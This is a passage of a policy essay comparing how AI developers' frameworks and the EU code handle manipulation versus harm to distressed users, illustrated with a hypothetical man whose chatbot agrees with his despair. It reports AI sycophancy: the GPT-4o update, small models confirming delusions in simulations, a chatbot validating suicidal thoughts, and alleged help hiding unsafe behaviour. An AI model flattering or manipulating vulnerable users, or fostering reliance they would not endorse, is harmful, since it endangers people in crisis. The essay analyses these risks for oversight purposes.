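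OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Until April 2025 it tested how persuasive its models were, and recent ones had reached "medium" risk, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. It then removed persuasion from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
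- Researchers can measure the capability.
- The harm could be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm would be new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way or on the same scale without advanced AI.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not specify which ones persuasion failed. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

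Ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Keeping the old persuasion category probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, because its tests measured how well a model argues rather than whether it agrees too much.

Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026, when the company published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said the framework explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and Europe. The framework describes harmful manipulation in terms of influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. It sets no risk levels for manipulation, and OpenAI prefers to monitor for it after release rather than test for it beforehand.

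Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also added harmful manipulation in a revision that followed the European code and new laws in New York and California. Microsoft has not yet set a threshold, and notes that risks from persuasion often come from particular products and conversations rather than from the model alone. These documents are not independent judgments that manipulation is a separate category, because both companies were responding to some of the same rules.

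### Why a high threshold can miss a few vulnerable users

Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users, and that one in 1,000 is in such despair that too much agreement could be dangerous. Suppose also that in a year the chatbot's agreement leads to the death of one in 5,000 of those people. These figures are invented. The number of deaths is

$$500{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 100$$

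If a chatbot caused 100 deaths in a year, that would be a disaster by the standards of most consumer products, but it would fall far short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's newer framework has a lower threshold, which includes a risk of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses "arising from a single incident". The chatbot would have caused twice that many deaths, but in 100 separate incidents. Google gives no number for severe harm, and because its definition refers to expected harm, its staff could in principle add up small risks across many users.

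The size of the threshold is one problem. Another is that these frameworks mainly measure a model's capabilities, and a companion chatbot needs little capability to agree with someone who feels hopeless. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, small open models confirmed users' delusions most often. A capability threshold could therefore miss the models that handle such users worst. The European code has a similar problem because it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. However, it directs developers to consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and lists public mental health among the risks to consider.

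Frameworks for misuse also assume that somebody wants to cause harm. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers whether another public model has the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release may add little risk. That makes sense for a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack and will use whichever model provides it. But the man isn't looking for a chatbot that will deepen his despair, so the existence of a worse one doesn't make his any safer. Google also recommends protecting models from theft once they reach the manipulation threshold, but this wouldn't help him.

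There is still a good case for high thresholds. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. A framework designed to prevent a biological attack doesn't have to cover every bad conversation. The gap matters only if the teams responsible for those conversations cannot delay a release. In principle they can, because OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

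### Rules and tests for users in distress

Rules for model behaviour come closer to the man's case. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed preventing serious harm to users among its aims and told models to support people's relationships in the real world, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs linked to distress, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. The last rule could apply to a man who says only that his family would be better off without him.

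In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18. They call for extra care over self-harm, disordered eating, romantic role-play and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The last of these could matter a good deal, because several families allege that chatbots helped their relatives hide what they were doing.

OpenAI has since reorganised the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) bases its guidance on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of it. The man's requests suggest that he wants sympathy and company, but he also values his family. A model would have to notice that his requests diverge from what he values. OpenAI says it made the change because more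 capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

Anthropic separates manipulation from wellbeing more clearly. The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* treats avoiding manipulation as part of honesty, and concern for users' wellbeing as part of helpfulness. To avoid manipulation, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. For the sake of users' wellbeing, it should not try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake, though reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while helping them find other sources. A companion chatbot could therefore follow the rule on manipulation and still encourage reliance that its user would not endorse.

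Companies publish more test results for distress than for manipulation. OpenAI's October 2025 update dealt with psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance as separate areas. On emotional reliance, the company trained the model to recognise when someone was treating it as a main source of support and to encourage contact with other people, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. OpenAI said it would expect the same of future models. The Decoder reports that the update raised the model's score on suicide and self-harm from 77 to 91 per cent, and that scores in the other two areas rose much further. Another set of OpenAI's tests gave the older model 87 per cent on self-harm, so the size of the improvement depends partly on the prompts. The company also reported that the updated model was more than 95 per cent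 reliable in long, difficult conversations. That is a high score, but someone who returns every night gives the model many chances to fail. If it had a 95 per cent chance of responding well on each of the man's 21 nights, and each night were independent of the others, the chance that it would respond well on all of them would be

$$0.95^{21} \approx 0.34$$

So there would be about a two-in-three chance of at least one bad night. But the nights would not be independent, because a model whose memory includes agreeing with him yesterday may be more likely to agree today.

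Later system cards, which developers publish about new models, also report results in these areas, including declines such as the one Anthropic found in Claude Mythos 5. Even bad results are useful, because a company can't fix a decline it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's May 2026 framework does not commit OpenAI to a comparable score for manipulation.

### One conversation under each scheme

Suppose the man had been using a large developer's general assistant rather than a companion app. On the last of the 21 nights, he writes that his family would be better off without him, and the assistant replies that this must be painful to have realised. By morning he is in hospital with serious injuries from self-harm. His brother finds the conversation and complains to the company.

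The table shows how each scheme would deal with this if it applied to the developer.

| Scheme | Category | Test before release | Who would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Risks to autonomy, overlapping with manipulation | None, as it is a review of research | Nobody |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | None, unless such cases add up to severe harm | Experiments on changing beliefs and behaviour | Probably not the staff who apply the framework |
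| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None | None | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | None, as there is no influence campaign | None for manipulation | Incident response staff, after the complaint |
| OpenAI's behaviour rules | Emotional reliance and perhaps self-harm | Difficult conversations scored against the rules | Staff who test sensitive conversations |
| Anthropic's constitution and system cards | User wellbeing | Conversations about suicide and self-harm | Staff who test and monitor safeguards |
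| EU code of practice | A serious incident, and perhaps a risk to public mental health | Only if the developer identified that risk | The developer's incident staff and the European AI Office |

The tests for distress are the most likely to catch the reply before anyone gets hurt, but they could still miss it. The man never mentions suicide, and his dependence on the assistant shows in his nightly visits rather than in any one message. A test that starts a new conversation each time would give the model no sign of that dependence.

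Once a user has been injured, the European code becomes the most demanding scheme. A developer must report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within 10 days. This applies if the model led to the harm directly or indirectly, or if the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did. The 100 deaths in the invented example could produce 100 reports, even though they would not meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The developer must also look for the root cause, including what the user wrote and which safeguards failed.

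These reports depend on someone discovering the conversation. If the man had become more hopeless without being seriously harmed, the developer would probably have had nothing to report. The code also applies to developers of the most advanced models, not to every company that builds a product with one. A small companion-app company could fall outside the code, although the developer of the underlying model should consider how others will use the model.

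If a political group used the same assistant to send a million voters tailored falsehoods about when to vote, that would count as harmful manipulation under the European code and OpenAI's newer framework. OpenAI's monitoring might detect it, but the tests for distress would not. A model could therefore pass every test for one of these problems and fail badly on the other.

### What the categories show about distinctness

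The documents provide little evidence about how the harm occurs, because their categories mostly reflect who is responsible and how large the harm is. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation in terms of influence campaigns doesn't establish that an agreeable reply works differently from an argument. Bengio and colleagues discuss engagement and sycophancy in both sections, which suggests that researchers haven't settled this either.

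Developers treat nudging users toward self-destructive actions as separable from persuasion. Their rules on reliance and delusions apply even if the model persuades nobody, and their rules on political manipulation don't depend on any user being mentally unwell. But developers can write a rule for a harm that has never happened, so these rules are less direct evidence that the two are separable than a documented injury would be.

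The evidence is strongest on remedies. Finding an influence campaign means looking for coordinated accounts and repeated messages, while helping someone in despair means changing how the model replies to them, possibly over several weeks. These tasks need different tests and expertise. But training a model to be less sycophantic could help with both, and under the European code a developer must report a death its model led to, whether the model argued for it, agreed with it or only supplied information.
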